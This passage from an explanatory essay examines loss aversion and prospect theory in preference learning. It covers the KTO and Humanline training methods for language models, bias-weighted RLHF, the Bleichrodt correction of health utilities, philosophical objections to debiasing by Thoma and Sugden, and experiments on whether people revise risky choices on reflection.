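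Lazzati and Metelli tested the model on 15 members of their laboratory. The participants considered a game with five steps and four levels, starting on the second level. At each step they could stay put for a payment of €0, €30, €100 or €500, depending on the level. They could also take double that amount with a one-in-five risk of dropping a level, or forgo payment for a one-in-three chance of moving up. They knew all the rules and said what they would do in 33 situations that differed in level, step and money earned so far. Ten of them chose differently depending on how much they had earned. This is direct evidence against models that ignore past earnings, though the group was small and the money was hypothetical.

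They then compared four utility curves. The last was derived separately for each participant from eight questions about simple gambles. For each curve, the figures show how far participants' behaviour fell short of the best possible, as a share of that best.

| Utility curve | Average shortfall |
|---|---|
| Straight line (risk neutral) | 28% |
| Square root (cautious) | 13% |
| Square (risk seeking) | 45% |
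| Each participant's own curve | 22% |

The measure is biased towards the square root, which seems to fit best. Someone who always earned 72% of the best total would fall short by 28% on the straight line, 15% on the square root and 48% on the square, whatever their attitude to risk. Those figures are so close to the averages that the ranking is only weak evidence of how cautious the participants were.

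The square root also did better than the participant's own curve for 12 of the 15 participants. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that people may be unable to carry their attitude toward single gambles into decisions with several steps, or that the square root happens to suit this game. If people do behave differently over several steps, a learner can't assume that a risk attitude measured with simple bets will still apply. The game involved no losses, so it did not test loss aversion. U could have a kink at a fixed total, but it cannot represent a reference point that moves during the game.

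Lazzati and Metelli want a system that imitates a person to copy that person's risk attitude too, so they judge its success by the person's own utility function, U. A designer who thought the person's caution was a mistake could keep the reward function, r, and replace U with a straight line, which would make the system risk-neutral.

### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

Prospect theory has also entered the training of language models. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method that learns from single answers marked as desirable or undesirable. This kind of feedback is cheaper to collect than the pairwise comparisons used in most reward modelling. There is no separate reward model. Instead, the implied reward of an answer y to a prompt x is

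r(x, y) = log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives that answer, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability under a fixed reference model, usually a copy from before this stage. If training has made an answer more likely, r is positive.

KTO compares r with a reference point z₀, the average of r over the answers the model itself would give. It measures how far the model has drifted overall. The value of an example is

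v = λ_D·σ(β(r − z₀)) if the answer is desirable

v = λ_U·σ(β(z₀ − r)) if the answer is undesirable

and training minimises the average of λ − v, using whichever λ applies. Here σ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley–Terry model. It replaces prospect theory's value curve, which caused numerical problems, and it likewise flattens out far from the reference point. β controls how quickly it does so.

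Suppose β = 0.1, z₀ = 2, r = 10 and both weights are 1. If the answer is desirable, its value is σ(0.8) ≈ 0.69 and it adds 0.31 to the loss. If it is undesirable, its value is 0.31 and it adds 0.69, so training lowers its probability. The reference point z₀ discourages crude changes, because if the model makes a good answer more likely in a way that also changes its other answers, z₀ rises too and the loss improves little. Calculating z₀ exactly would be slow, so KTO estimates it by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts, and uses zero if the estimate is negative.

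Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of answers. KTO matched or outperformed DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. In one comparison, switching from DPO to KTO raised the score on school mathematics problems from 40.0% to 53.5%, but lowered the score on a multilingual question-answering test from 36.5 to 31.2. Human judges preferred KTO's answers to the dataset's answers in 72.9% of 214 comparisons, against 62.1% for DPO. KTO also outperformed DPO after the researchers discarded up to 90% of the desirable examples from KTO's training data.

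Despite its name, KTO is not loss averse by default, because λ_D and λ_U are both 1. Ethayarajh and colleagues also varied λ_D while keeping λ_U at 1:

| Weight on desirable answers (λ_D) | School mathematics | Mixed reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 47.0% | 30.5% |
| 0.75 | 52.0% | 50.6% |
| 1.00 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 1.33 | 52.0% | 45.4% |
| 2.00 | 43.0% | 45.3% |

In the top row, undesirable answers count twice as much as desirable ones. This weighting is the closest to typical human loss aversion, and it has by far the worst score on the reasoning tasks. After adjusting for how common each kind of example is, Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend giving desirable answers 1 to 1.5 times the weight of undesirable ones. They suggest that giving undesirable answers more weight may work better when the priority is avoiding harm, such as toxic output.

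KTO's two weights also differ from prospect theory's λ, which applies to outcomes below the reference point. They depend on the answer's label, so λ_U applies to an undesirable answer even when the model has already become less likely to give it.

### Adding probability weighting

KTO left out probability weighting because people don't see the full range of answers a model might give. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) added it back in *Humanline* to explain why online training, which uses answers the current model has just produced, usually works better than offline training on a fixed collection of answers. They argue that fresh answers better match people's impression of what the model can produce. They also argue that people overestimate how often extreme answers occur, so training should reflect that distortion too.

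They proved that clipping, a common technique for keeping training stable, is a special case of sampling answers according to such distorted probabilities. Clipping limits the influence of a token (a word or part of a word) once its probability has moved too far from its earlier value. Their "humanline" methods clip these changes in probability before calculating the loss. They also update the reference model regularly, so the standard of comparison moves as the model improves.

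On instruction-following tasks, online training produced win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as offline training. The humanline methods closed that gap using the offline data, and one version trained more than six times as fast as its online counterpart. In mathematics, a humanline model that sampled new answers 1/64 as often as a standard online model reached the same accuracy, 59.3%. Most of the improvement in instruction following came from updating the reference model, and the rest came from clipping. The offline data still had to be good enough, and answers that had a very low probability under the starting model gave worse results.

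### A training loss and what users want

The success of these methods does not show that users are loss averse about answers, or that an assistant should be loss averse on their behalf. In KTO, a "gain" is a rise in the probability of an answer relative to the reference model, which users neither experience nor compare with z₀. The labels record whether someone approved of an answer, not how they feel about risking $100. The researchers chose λ_D and λ_U for their effect on performance instead of estimating them from people.

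Another plausible explanation for KTO's results is that it reduces the influence of mislabeled examples, which would help even if prospect theory were false. An example's influence on training is proportional to σ(1 − σ), where σ is the value of the S-shaped function. This is 0.25 at the reference point but only about 0.007 when β(r − z₀) reaches 5 or −5. KTO therefore largely ignores examples that are very hard to fit, many of which may have the wrong label. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest this as one reason for KTO's success, but warn that it can also make the method ignore difficult but correct examples.

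The humanline method also helped on mathematics problems, where an answer is right or wrong whatever the user thinks of losses. Liu and colleagues suggest that it may help because models reason in human language, but more stable training would also explain the gain. *MR-Align* (2025) uses KTO's loss function to make reasoning models more factual. It cites KTO's ability to learn from single labels and to cope with unequal numbers of good and bad examples, neither of which depends on how people value losses.

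Ethayarajh and colleagues say that people almost certainly judge text differently from monetary gambles. They also prove a result that limits what pairwise comparisons can reveal. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that people will choose the better of two answers 88% of the time whether the rewards are 3 and 1 or −1 and −3. With a reference point of zero, both answers are gains in the first case and losses in the second. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt therefore can't identify the user's reference point.

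To learn a user's risk attitude, a system would need evidence involving risk, such as the user's choices between a reliable plan and one that might do better or fail. KTO could train an assistant on approval or disapproval of its advice about such choices. Whether the assistant then recommended the $150/$100 gamble would depend mainly on which advice people approved of, not on the shape of KTO's loss function.

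### Giving suspect ratings less weight

A 2026 method treats such human patterns as distortions. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, try to recover the preferences that people would express without cognitive biases, and they name greater sensitivity to losses as one way in which ratings may be distorted. Standard reward modelling uses the same β for every comparison. Horter and colleagues ask a language model how likely it is that each chosen answer reflects a bias, then set

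β = σ(k(θ − D))

where D is that probability, θ is the point at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. A rating that looks sound gets a β near 1, and one that looks biased gets a β near 0.

Suppose three people prefer a biased answer and one prefers a sound answer. With β = 1 for everyone, the best-fitting reward model scores the biased answer 1.1 points higher. If the judge lowers β to 0.1 for the three suspect ratings, the sound answer scores about 1.6 points higher. The judge looks at the answer each person chose, so someone who avoids a common error on a tricky question keeps their full weight.

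Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to trigger biases, with simulated ratings that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. On the larger dataset, which covered 29 biases, the model chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time before training, 1.8% after training with a fixed β, and 67.6% after training with the adjusted β. The adjustment had almost no effect on the model's score in a separate test of truthfulness.

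The method depends on how well the judge identifies the biased answer. Accuracy improved by over 80 percentage points where the judge did so more than 85% of the time, but barely changed for the four biases where it did so less than 55% of the time. Horter and colleagues also used questions with known answers to choose k and θ, and 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge on the larger dataset.

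That works for many of the errors they studied. For example, people judge that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. Nothing comparable shows that refusing the $150/$100 gamble is wrong. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret ratings only where long-running psychological research has shown people to be less rational. Whether research has shown this for loss aversion is disputed.

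If a designer told the judge to treat loss aversion as a bias anyway, the effect would depend on the other raters. When everyone prefers advice to refuse the gamble, lowering β only weakens the evidence, and the reward model still scores refusing higher. When three people prefer that advice and one prefers advice to accept, the calculation above applies, and the reward model scores accepting higher. Chapman and colleagues found that about half of Americans give losses less weight than gains, so a large group of raters would probably include many who approve of accepting. The system would then advise loss-averse users according to the tastes of loss-tolerant raters, without learning what the loss-averse users would want if they were free of bias.

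## Correcting choices with prospect theory, and the objections

A system can also estimate what loss-averse people would choose without the supposed bias by correcting their own choices instead of relying on other raters' tastes. *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory* (Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, 2001) proposes using prospect theory to infer a person's basic utility from their answers, then dropping loss aversion (λ) and probability weighting and recommending the option with the highest expected basic utility. In terms of inverse reinforcement learning, basic utility is the reward function, while λ and the probability weights belong to the planner.

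For someone who values money linearly and has λ = 2, this makes the $150/$100 gamble worth +25, so an assistant using the method would accept the gamble the person refuses.

Bleichrodt and colleagues were concerned with health care. A publicly funded health service has to compare treatments for different conditions, so economists give each state of health a number, from 0 for death to 1 for full health. Multiplying that number by the years a patient spends in the state gives quality-adjusted life years. The numbers come from surveys, and two ways of asking about the same state often give different answers.

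### Deriving the correction

In the standard gamble, also called probability equivalence, an interviewer asks people to compare living in some state of health, such as chronic pain, with having an operation that brings full health with probability p and immediate death otherwise. The interviewer varies p until the two options seem equally good. Under expected utility, the state's utility is that value of p.

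Prospect theory gives a different figure. The painful state stays the same throughout the question, so Bleichrodt and colleagues suppose that people use it as their reference point. Full health is then a gain and death a loss. If U is the basic utility of the state, the operation is worth

U + w⁺(p)·(1 − U) − λ·w⁻(1 − p)·U

The second term is the weighted improvement from U to 1, and the third is the weighted loss from U to 0. When the person is indifferent, the operation is worth exactly U, so the gain and loss terms must cancel:

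w⁺(p)·(1 − U) = λ·w⁻(1 − p)·U

Solving for U gives

U = w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + λ·w⁻(1 − p))

If λ is 1 and the weights equal the probabilities, the formula returns p.

Suppose a patient is indifferent at p = 0.85. At the 1992 estimates, the 85% chance of full health has a weight of about 0.654 and the 15% chance of death a weight of about 0.217. With λ = 2.25,

U = 0.654 / (0.654 + 2.25×0.217) ≈ 0.57

The correction lowers the utility of the state from 0.85 to 0.57. Correcting only for λ would give 0.72, and correcting only for probability weighting would give 0.75.

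The correction matters a great deal to a health service because it makes the treatment look nearly three times as valuable. Curing the condition adds 0.43 quality-adjusted life years per year on the corrected figure, compared with 0.15 on the uncorrected one. The correction matters even more to the patient, because a doctor who relied on it would recommend an operation with a 60% chance of full health and a 40% chance of death, although the patient has said they would accept at most a 15% risk of death.

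### Testing the correction

The other standard question, certainty equivalence, keeps the gamble the same and varies the sure state of health until the two seem equally good. Under expected utility it should give the same results as the first question, but it usually makes people look less cautious. Bleichrodt and colleagues explain this by proposing that people no longer use the sure state as their reference point, because it keeps changing. If they use death instead, every outcome is a gain, so λ plays no part and the utility of the state they choose is w⁺(p).

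In their experiment, 48 participants answered both kinds of question. The two sets of answers disagreed systematically under expected utility, but the discrepancies disappeared after the researchers corrected the answers with the 1992 parameters.

A broader test was less successful. In *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005) used five methods to measure the utility of two health states over periods of 13, 24 and 38 years. They paid 65 economics students in Murcia to attend five sessions, at least a week apart. For each state and period, they compared all ten pairs of methods. Under expected utility, six to nine of the ten differences were significant. With the 1992 parameters, four to seven were still significant. The number fell to between one and four only when the researchers fitted the parameters to the students'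 own answers.

The correction could also go too far. For the milder state over 24 years, the median student was indifferent at p = 0.68 in the first kind of question. In the second, the median student needed 27 years in that state, rather than 24, to match the gamble. If every year counts equally, the two answers imply utilities of about 0.68 and 0.60. Correcting them with the 1992 parameters gives about 0.40 and 0.46, so the two still differ, but the second is now higher. It is therefore risky to correct someone's choices with a single set of published parameters.

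Measuring the parameters for each person seems to work better. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, estimated loss aversion and probability weighting separately for 99 students in Rotterdam. They compared the standard gamble with the time trade-off, a riskless method in which people say how many years in full health would be as good as a longer time in worse health. The standard gamble usually gives higher utilities, but after correction the differences disappeared for all three health states. Lipman, Attema and Versteegh (2022), in *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off*, extended this kind of correction to 150 members of the general public and to health states worse than death.

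These results support prospect theory's explanation of why survey methods disagree, but they don't show that loss aversion is a mistake, and Lipman and colleagues explicitly decline to call it irrational. A genuine dislike of losses would also affect some questions more than others, so removing its effect could make the answers agree even if it was part of what people wanted.

### Four premises

Using the corrected utilities to choose for someone requires a longer argument, with four premises:

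1. Expected utility is the right standard for choices under risk.
2. Prospect theory describes how people choose.
3. Basic utility measures how much a person values each outcome.
4. λ and probability weighting are errors in pursuing those values.

If all four are true, an adviser who maximises expected basic utility serves the person's own goals better than the person does. Thoma calls such intervention "means paternalism", because it overrides people's judgment about how to reach their goals but leaves the goals to them. Many economists who otherwise oppose paternalism accept this kind.

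The first premise supports less than it seems to. The person with λ = 2 values money linearly and weights probabilities correctly. As long as their reference point stays at their present wealth, all their choices fit expected utility, with a utility function twice as steep below that level as above it. Refusing the $150/$100 gamble breaks none of the axioms. Their choices violate the axioms when the reference point moves and they choose differently between the same final outcomes. Even then, the axioms don't show that the refusal was the mistake.

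Bleichrodt and colleagues partly recognised this. Sugden (2022) writes in *Debiasing or regularisation?* that they meant to correct loss aversion only where the framing of the question creates the difference between a gain and a loss. If a loss from the status quo is worse for "intrinsic reasons", they count its extra weight as genuine utility.

The exception can change the recommendation. Suppose the patient's corrected utility is 0.57, but losing the health they already have really is 2.25 times as bad as an equal gain would be good. An adviser who dropped only probability weighting would recommend the operation when the chance of full health was above about 75%, since at that point the gain and the loss balance:

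0.75×(1 − 0.57) ≈ 2.25×0.25×0.57 ≈ 0.32

Without the exception, the adviser would recommend it at any chance above 57%, so someone has to decide whether the exception applies before using the formula.

### Whether basic utility captures a person's ends

Thoma grants the first two premises and disputes the others. She argues that choices can't establish that basic utility measures everything a person cares about. Whether an analyst should use basic utility or the version that includes λ depends on whether λ is a value or a bias, and the person's choices don't show which it is.

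A defender of correcting choices could test whether people still give losses extra weight when the choice is reworded, since Bleichrodt and colleagues associate the bias with irrelevant reframing. Thoma replies that this is hard to do in practice. The test also assumes that people's ends can't depend on how they see a situation. That is a substantial claim about what people are allowed to value, and an adviser who enforces it is no longer leaving the ends to them.

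People may also care about risk itself, as Stefánsson and Bradley's mountaineer does. A patient may dread months of uncertainty before an operation, or want to be sure of seeing a child's wedding, and basic utility may leave out such concerns. If a person's concerns about risk conflict with each other, the fault is in their goals. Resolving that conflict for them is a more serious form of paternalism than finding them a better way to reach a settled goal.

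Even when people care only about outcomes, basic utility may be the wrong measure. The utility curve in an expected-utility model can reflect pure caution as well as the value of outcomes, as with the Cookie Monster. Fitting prospect theory solves this only if the loss-aversion parameter λ and probability weighting account for all of the caution.

Some evidence suggests that they do. Thoma cites research by Mohammed Abdellaoui, Carolina Barrios and Peter Wakker, who compared prospect-theory utilities with people's judgments of how strongly they preferred one sure outcome to another, and found that the two measures agreed. This is the best empirical support for the third premise. But the gambles had only two outcomes, both gains, so the study could not show whether removing λ gives the right measure when people face losses.

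Thoma concludes that an adviser may know that a person's choices violate expected utility theory without knowing how to help. The person may pursue their ends badly, but at least knows what those ends are.

### The closest-fitting expected utility model

Thoma's second objection holds even if basic utility measures a person's ends perfectly. The correction makes the person risk neutral about value, so a gamble is always worth the average value of its outcomes. The axioms of expected utility don't require this, since the Cookie Monster can satisfy them and still be cautious.

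She compares the correction to a policy-maker who makes a traveller take the right-hand road when the left-hand road is just as good. The traveller still reaches their goal, but the intervention has not helped them. If several attitudes to risk are reasonable, an adviser who imposes one of them does something similar.

The fourth premise assumes that people are trying to be risk neutral about value and that every departure is a slip. Thoma finds this implausible because people's attitudes to risk vary so much. They would probably still be somewhat cautious if they revised their own choices to satisfy the axioms.

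She therefore prefers to find the expected-utility model closest to the person's actual choices, which makes the choices consistent while changing them as little as possible. She credits this procedure to Harrison and Ng.

The patient from the earlier example shows how much the two methods can differ. In the first kind of question, the patient treats their state of health as equal to an 85% chance of full health. Suppose they answer the second kind as prospect theory predicts, using the 1992 parameters and death as the reference point. They will then treat the same state as equal to about a 76% chance, because w⁺(0.76) is about 0.57. No expected-utility model can fit both answers. If the analyst weights them equally and minimises the squared errors, the closest model puts the state's utility at about 0.80, halfway between the two.

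| How an adviser uses the answers | Recommends the operation if the chance of full health is above |
|---|---|
| First answer at face value | 85% |
| Closest expected-utility model | 80% |
| Second answer at face value | 76% |
| Weighting dropped, λ kept as a value | 75% |
| λ and weighting both dropped | 57% |

If the operation has a 70% chance of success, the full correction recommends it and the closest-fitting model does not. The patient's answers conflict on whether 80% is enough, but the patient would refuse at 70% in both kinds of question. To defend the recommendation, a debiaser must show that the patient required too high a chance of success in both answers, and the inconsistency between them is not evidence of that.

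Thoma's alternative also has problems. The closest model depends on which questions the analyst asked. If nine questions were of the first kind and one of the second, the best compromise would move from 0.80 to about 0.84, even though the patient had not changed. The prospect-theory estimate would stay at 0.57 if the theory and its parameters were right. A closest fit also preserves ordinary mistakes, since it treats the answer to a misread question as a preference like any other.

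Fitting small bets can also have absurd consequences for large ones, much as in Rabin's theorem. Suppose an analyst knows only that a person is indifferent to an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. A standard exponential utility function, u(x) = −e^(−ax), fits this exactly with a ≈ 0.0048. But the fitted model predicts that the person will reject any bet with an even chance of losing $150, however large the prize. A person with λ = 2 would take that bet if the prize were over $300.

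A utility function with a kink at present wealth avoids this, but the kink stays at that level when the person's wealth changes. If they win $1,000, the model predicts they will be risk neutral about the next $100. An analyst who wants to use Thoma's method therefore needs choices from the range of stakes and situations in which the adviser will act.

### The search for a true preference

Sugden objects to the assumption, which both methods can seem to share, that people have a true preference behind the inconsistent choices. His example closely resembles the $150/$100 gamble. Someone wins a competition and can take either €100 for certain or an even chance of €250 or nothing. They can see both options as gains, or they can regard the €100 as already theirs, which makes the gamble an even chance of gaining another €150 or losing €100.

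With λ = 2 and linear value, the gamble is worth 125 on the first view, against 100 for the sure prize, so the person gambles. On the second view it is worth −25, so they keep the €100. Sugden compares the two views to the drawing that can be seen as a vase or as two faces, neither of which is the correct way to see it. The person may understand that the money is the same, yet feel drawn to a different option under each description and have no settled preference between them.

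Expected utility theory can't determine the person's missing preference, because many different orderings of the options satisfy its axioms. One of the axioms, completeness, requires people to rank every pair of options or be indifferent between them, but being undecided isn't a logical error.

Sugden thinks prospect theory can't supply it either. The theory describes five influences on choice. People respond to better outcomes, to higher chances of getting them and to the riskiness of an option. They also react more strongly to losses than to gains, and are especially sensitive to changes in probability near 0% and 100%. Debiasing treats the first three influences as genuine preference and the last two as distortion. The theory fits choices better because it includes all five, but a good fit doesn't show which of them a person would endorse.

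What counts as a bias rather than a genuine preference can depend on the version of prospect theory. Sugden infers that Tversky and Kahneman would have regarded the flattening of their 1992 value curve as a bias too. Bleichrodt and colleagues instead attach utility to final outcomes and keep whatever curvature they find.

Suppose someone must choose between $100 for certain and an even chance of $210 or nothing. If the 1992 curve, with its exponent of 0.88, measures value, the gamble is worth 96% as much as the sure sum. If the curvature is a bias and money has linear value, the gamble is worth 5% more than the sure sum. Deciding how much bias to remove can therefore reverse the recommendation, even when no losses are involved.

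Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, make a related criticism of behavioural economics in general. They argue that economists who try to recover true preferences picture a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. On this view, the shell produces mistakes and the agent inside has consistent preferences. They object that economists have no psychological account of how that inner agent reasons or why its preferences would be consistent.

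In one experiment, students who owned a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Owning a mug for a few minutes seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

Better reasoning would not necessarily settle such cases. Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, an enormous memory and perfect self-control, but otherwise resembles an ordinary man called Joe. In a cafeteria, Joe is more likely to choose cream cake if it is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner may be too, because a prominent cake can make anyone want cake, and logic cannot determine how strong that desire should be.

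Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are mistakes. When energy companies sell the same product and a customer doesn't pick the cheapest tariff, it is reasonable to assume that the customer would have preferred to pay less. The prices rank the tariffs regardless of how the customer felt, but no comparable ranking shows how much more a person should care about losing $100 than about winning it.

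### Regularisation

Sugden does not think Bleichrodt and colleagues need the idea of a true preference. He suggests reading their method as regularisation, a way to turn inconsistent choices into a consistent measure of welfare that public officials can use.

The official first picks a theory that describes people's choices, such as prospect theory, then a standard that the official's own decisions must meet, such as expected utility, and a rule for getting from one to the other. The 2001 method's rule keeps the estimated utility function and sets λ and the weighting parameters to 1. Sugden shows that this rule has two attractive properties. The standard is a special case of the descriptive theory, and anyone whose choices already meet the standard keeps their preferences.

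On this reading, only officials have a duty to be consistent. Citizens can take one decision at a time and see no need to make their choices fit together. A health service that divides a limited budget between patients owes them a coherent justification, and it must still decide when their survey answers conflict. It can say that it followed citizens' preferences as far as its own standard of consistency allowed, without accusing anyone of a mistake.

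Much of the 2001 paper fits this interpretation. Bleichrodt and colleagues attributed inconsistencies to deficiencies in the survey methods, not to irrationality in the respondents. They admitted that the existence of true preferences was controversial and that there was "no gold standard for utility". But they also described their results as a closer approximation to true utility, which sounds much more like debiasing.

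Regularisation can produce different numbers depending on the method. Sugden calls the 2001 procedure structural regularisation and distinguishes it from direct regularisation, which fits an expected-utility model straight to people's choices, as Thoma recommends. He leaves open which is better. For the patient in the example, structural regularisation gives 0.57 and direct regularisation gives about 0.80. Two health services could publish these different figures for the same state of health while both describing their procedures honestly.

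Sugden also extends the idea to financial advice. A client may want a portfolio that reflects their attitude to risk and follows from a consistent view of their interests, without knowing what that view would be. An adviser can ask about risk and turn the answers into an expected-utility model. An AI assistant could do the same if its user had delegated the decision. Its designers would have to say that they had chosen a rule for handling losses, not discovered what the user wanted all along. Regularisation doesn't forbid them to overrule a user's own choices, but Sugden thinks anyone who does this should be open about being paternalistic.

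### How a debiaser can reply

A defender of the 2001 method can point out that leaving the answers uncorrected also involves an assumption. A health service that uses the patient's 0.85 without correction assumes that the patient follows expected utility, which their other answer contradicts. Bleichrodt and colleagues proposed their correction for situations where someone has to decide and the available data are "quick and dirty". This defence is good against people who want to keep using the raw figures, but weaker against Thoma, whose alternative also resolves the inconsistency and stays closer to what the patient said.

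Debiasers can also reject the idea of an inner agent. The philosopher Daniel Hausman treats preferences as overall judgments about which option is better. Judgments can rest on poor reasoning, so we can call some preferences mistaken without assuming that the correct ones already exist in the mind. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden acknowledge in their reply to Hausman, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticise.

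A later paper, *The econ within or the econ above*, defends the idea differently, by separating procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes are consistent. A corrected preference can then be one that meets the structural requirements, which answers the charge of bad psychology because it assumes no hidden reasoner. But many sets of preferences are consistent, including one in which the patient's utility is 0.80 and one in which it is 0.57, so a debiaser still needs a reason to choose the second.

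The agreement between prospect-theory utilities and judgments about sure outcomes may provide part of that reason. If two very different methods give the same numbers, they may be measuring something real about how much people value outcomes. That would give the debiaser a good answer to the doubt about the third premise, at least for gains. To justify the recommended operation, the debiaser would also have to show that a reasonable person maximises the average of those values, which the measurements can't show.

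Bleichrodt and colleagues thought it better to show people their inconsistent answers and ask them to reconsider, and offered the correction formula only for cases where this was impossible. Infante and colleagues give the example of a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's old survey answers. Most users of an AI assistant can answer questions, so an assistant that followed the 2001 proposal would have to ask a user who had refused the $150/$100 gamble to reconsider before accepting it for them.

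## Loss aversion after reflection and in experience

If a user still refuses the $150/$100 gamble after an assistant asks them to reconsider it, the extra weight they give losses looks more like a value than a bias, and the reverse is true if they change their mind. Several experiments have applied this reflection test to risky choices. Other researchers have used an experience test, which compares the weight people give a loss when they choose with how bad the loss feels when it happens.

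### Hearing the other side's argument

The reflection test goes back to a meeting in Paris in 1952, where Maurice Allais gave the statistician Leonard Savage his choice problems. Savage's answers violated an axiom of his own version of expected utility theory. On reflection he changed them, and he later wrote that he had corrected an error. Allais thought the original answers were reasonable.

In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?*, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974) gave 29 people Allais's problems, presented each person with an argument for the opposite position, and let them answer again. Few people changed their answers, and breaking the axiom remained the most common response. The choices were hypothetical, and the group was too small for firm conclusions.

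Researchers at the University of Osnabrück later repeated the test with 147 people and paid them for one of their choices. Sixty people initially broke the axiom, and 32 of them obeyed it after reading Savage's argument. The 87 who had obeyed it at first read Allais's argument instead, and 31 of them switched to the pattern he defended. The total number of violations hardly changed, but they had been haphazard and now mostly followed Allais's pattern. Fifty people broke the axiom that way, and only 11 broke it in the opposite way, which nobody had argued for.

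This is a problem for any assistant that explains why a choice is irrational and then records the user's second answer as their considered view. Savage's argument persuaded 53% of its readers and Allais's persuaded 36%, so people's considered views depended partly on which argument they read. Obedience to the experimenter is unlikely to explain all of this, since Savage's argument persuaded a larger share. But an assistant that presented only one side would still bias users' second answers.

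### Choosing a rule and then breaking it

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tried to avoid lecturing people by letting them choose their own principles first. They recruited 110 people, mainly students at Ohio State University, and showed them abstract rules drawn with coloured circles. The transitivity rule, for instance, picks A over C for anyone who has chosen A over B and B over C. If participants selected a rule, it could make a choice for them that determined their pay; otherwise they would make that choice themselves.

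Participants then made 33 choices between lotteries, many of which earlier researchers had used to show that people break the rules. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had selected and their choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither.

About 85% of participants selected each of the six standard axioms, though selecting a rule did not make them less likely to break it. To check that people were not just agreeing with whatever they were shown, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each axiom, such as a rule that picks C over A after the choices above. Only about 10% selected those. Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran a shorter online experiment with 500 people that focused on the independence axiom, which the Allais choices violate.

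| Rule that the choices conflicted with | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms, laboratory | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Transitivity, laboratory | 66% | 5% | 17% | 12% |
| Independence, laboratory | 34% | 16% | 47% | 3% |
| Independence, online | 31% | 24% | 40% | 5% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 31% | 22% | 41% | 6% |

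Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret a change of choices as a sign that the original choice was a mistake. This is convincing for transitivity, because most people who noticed that their preferences were circular fixed them. The case is much weaker for independence, which matters more for attitudes to risk. In the last two rows of the table, people who had selected a deliberately absurd rule changed their choices to fit it about as often as people who had selected independence, a central rule of decision theory. Far fewer people selected the absurd rule in the first place (25% against 75%), and those who did had understood the instructions less well, but the similar rates still weaken the inference that a changed choice was a mistake.

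Some of these revisions may therefore come from a wish to seem consistent. Scores on a test of cognitive reflection, which uses puzzles with tempting wrong answers, also support this. Online participants with below-average scores changed their choices in 36% of conflicts with the independence axiom and dropped the axiom in 17%. Those with above-average scores changed their choices in 27% and dropped the axiom in 30%. If revision mainly corrected reasoning errors, we would expect higher scorers to change their choices to fit the axiom at least as often as lower scorers.

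Leaving a conflict alone is also hard to interpret. Participants left 31% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity for a given axiom and 40% at the last. One version of the experiment charged participants $1 to choose for themselves. This led them to select more rules and so face more conflicts, and the share they left unresolved rose from 33% to 65%. Many people were probably tired rather than convinced that their choices were right. An assistant that kept asking its user to reconsider would have the same problem and learn less from each answer.

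### Reconsidered retirement plans

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, never mentioned an axiom to their participants. They asked 596 Cornell students to imagine investing for retirement, where each outcome was the amount they could spend every year from the age of 65. In one version, a safe plan chosen at 35 paid $100,000 a year. A risky plan led with equal probability to a good or a bad position at 50, where the student faced another choice:

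| Position at 50 | Safe option | Risky option, at even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Good | $150,000 | $225,000 or $108,000 |
| Bad | $72,000 | $108,000 or $52,000 |

The researchers presented the same decisions in seven ways. One plan was to gamble at every point, which gave a 25% chance of $225,000, a 50% chance of $108,000 and a 25% chance of $52,000. Some screens showed this plan as a tree with two stages of chance, and others showed only the final probabilities. When students compared it with a plan to gamble only in the bad position, 26% of those who later returned for a second session gave different answers to the two displays.

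After the students made all their choices, a computer showed them pairs of answers that didn't match and asked whether it made sense for the answers to differ. Students could make the answers agree in either direction, keep both or swap both. As a placebo, the computer also showed them pairs that already matched. Among students who attended both sessions, two to four weeks apart, 46% of mismatched pairs ended in agreement, while students changed only 1.9% of the matching pairs. Over the two sessions, the share of possible inconsistencies that they committed fell from 22.4% to 8.4%. Circular rankings fell from 38.1% of the possible cases to 5.3%.

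The placebo shows that people do not change an answer merely because someone asks about it. It cannot rule out pressure altogether, because the screen for a mismatched pair hinted that something had gone wrong and the placebo screen did not. On the mismatched-pair screen, students read that they had chosen one option in one question "but" the other in another.

In 46% of cases, students who revised their answers said they had made a mistake, and in another 38% they said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both as endorsements of consistency because they think deliberation had helped the students understand their preferences. But a student whose wants changed during the session may have wanted something different beforehand. If so, the procedure created part of the preference it measured.

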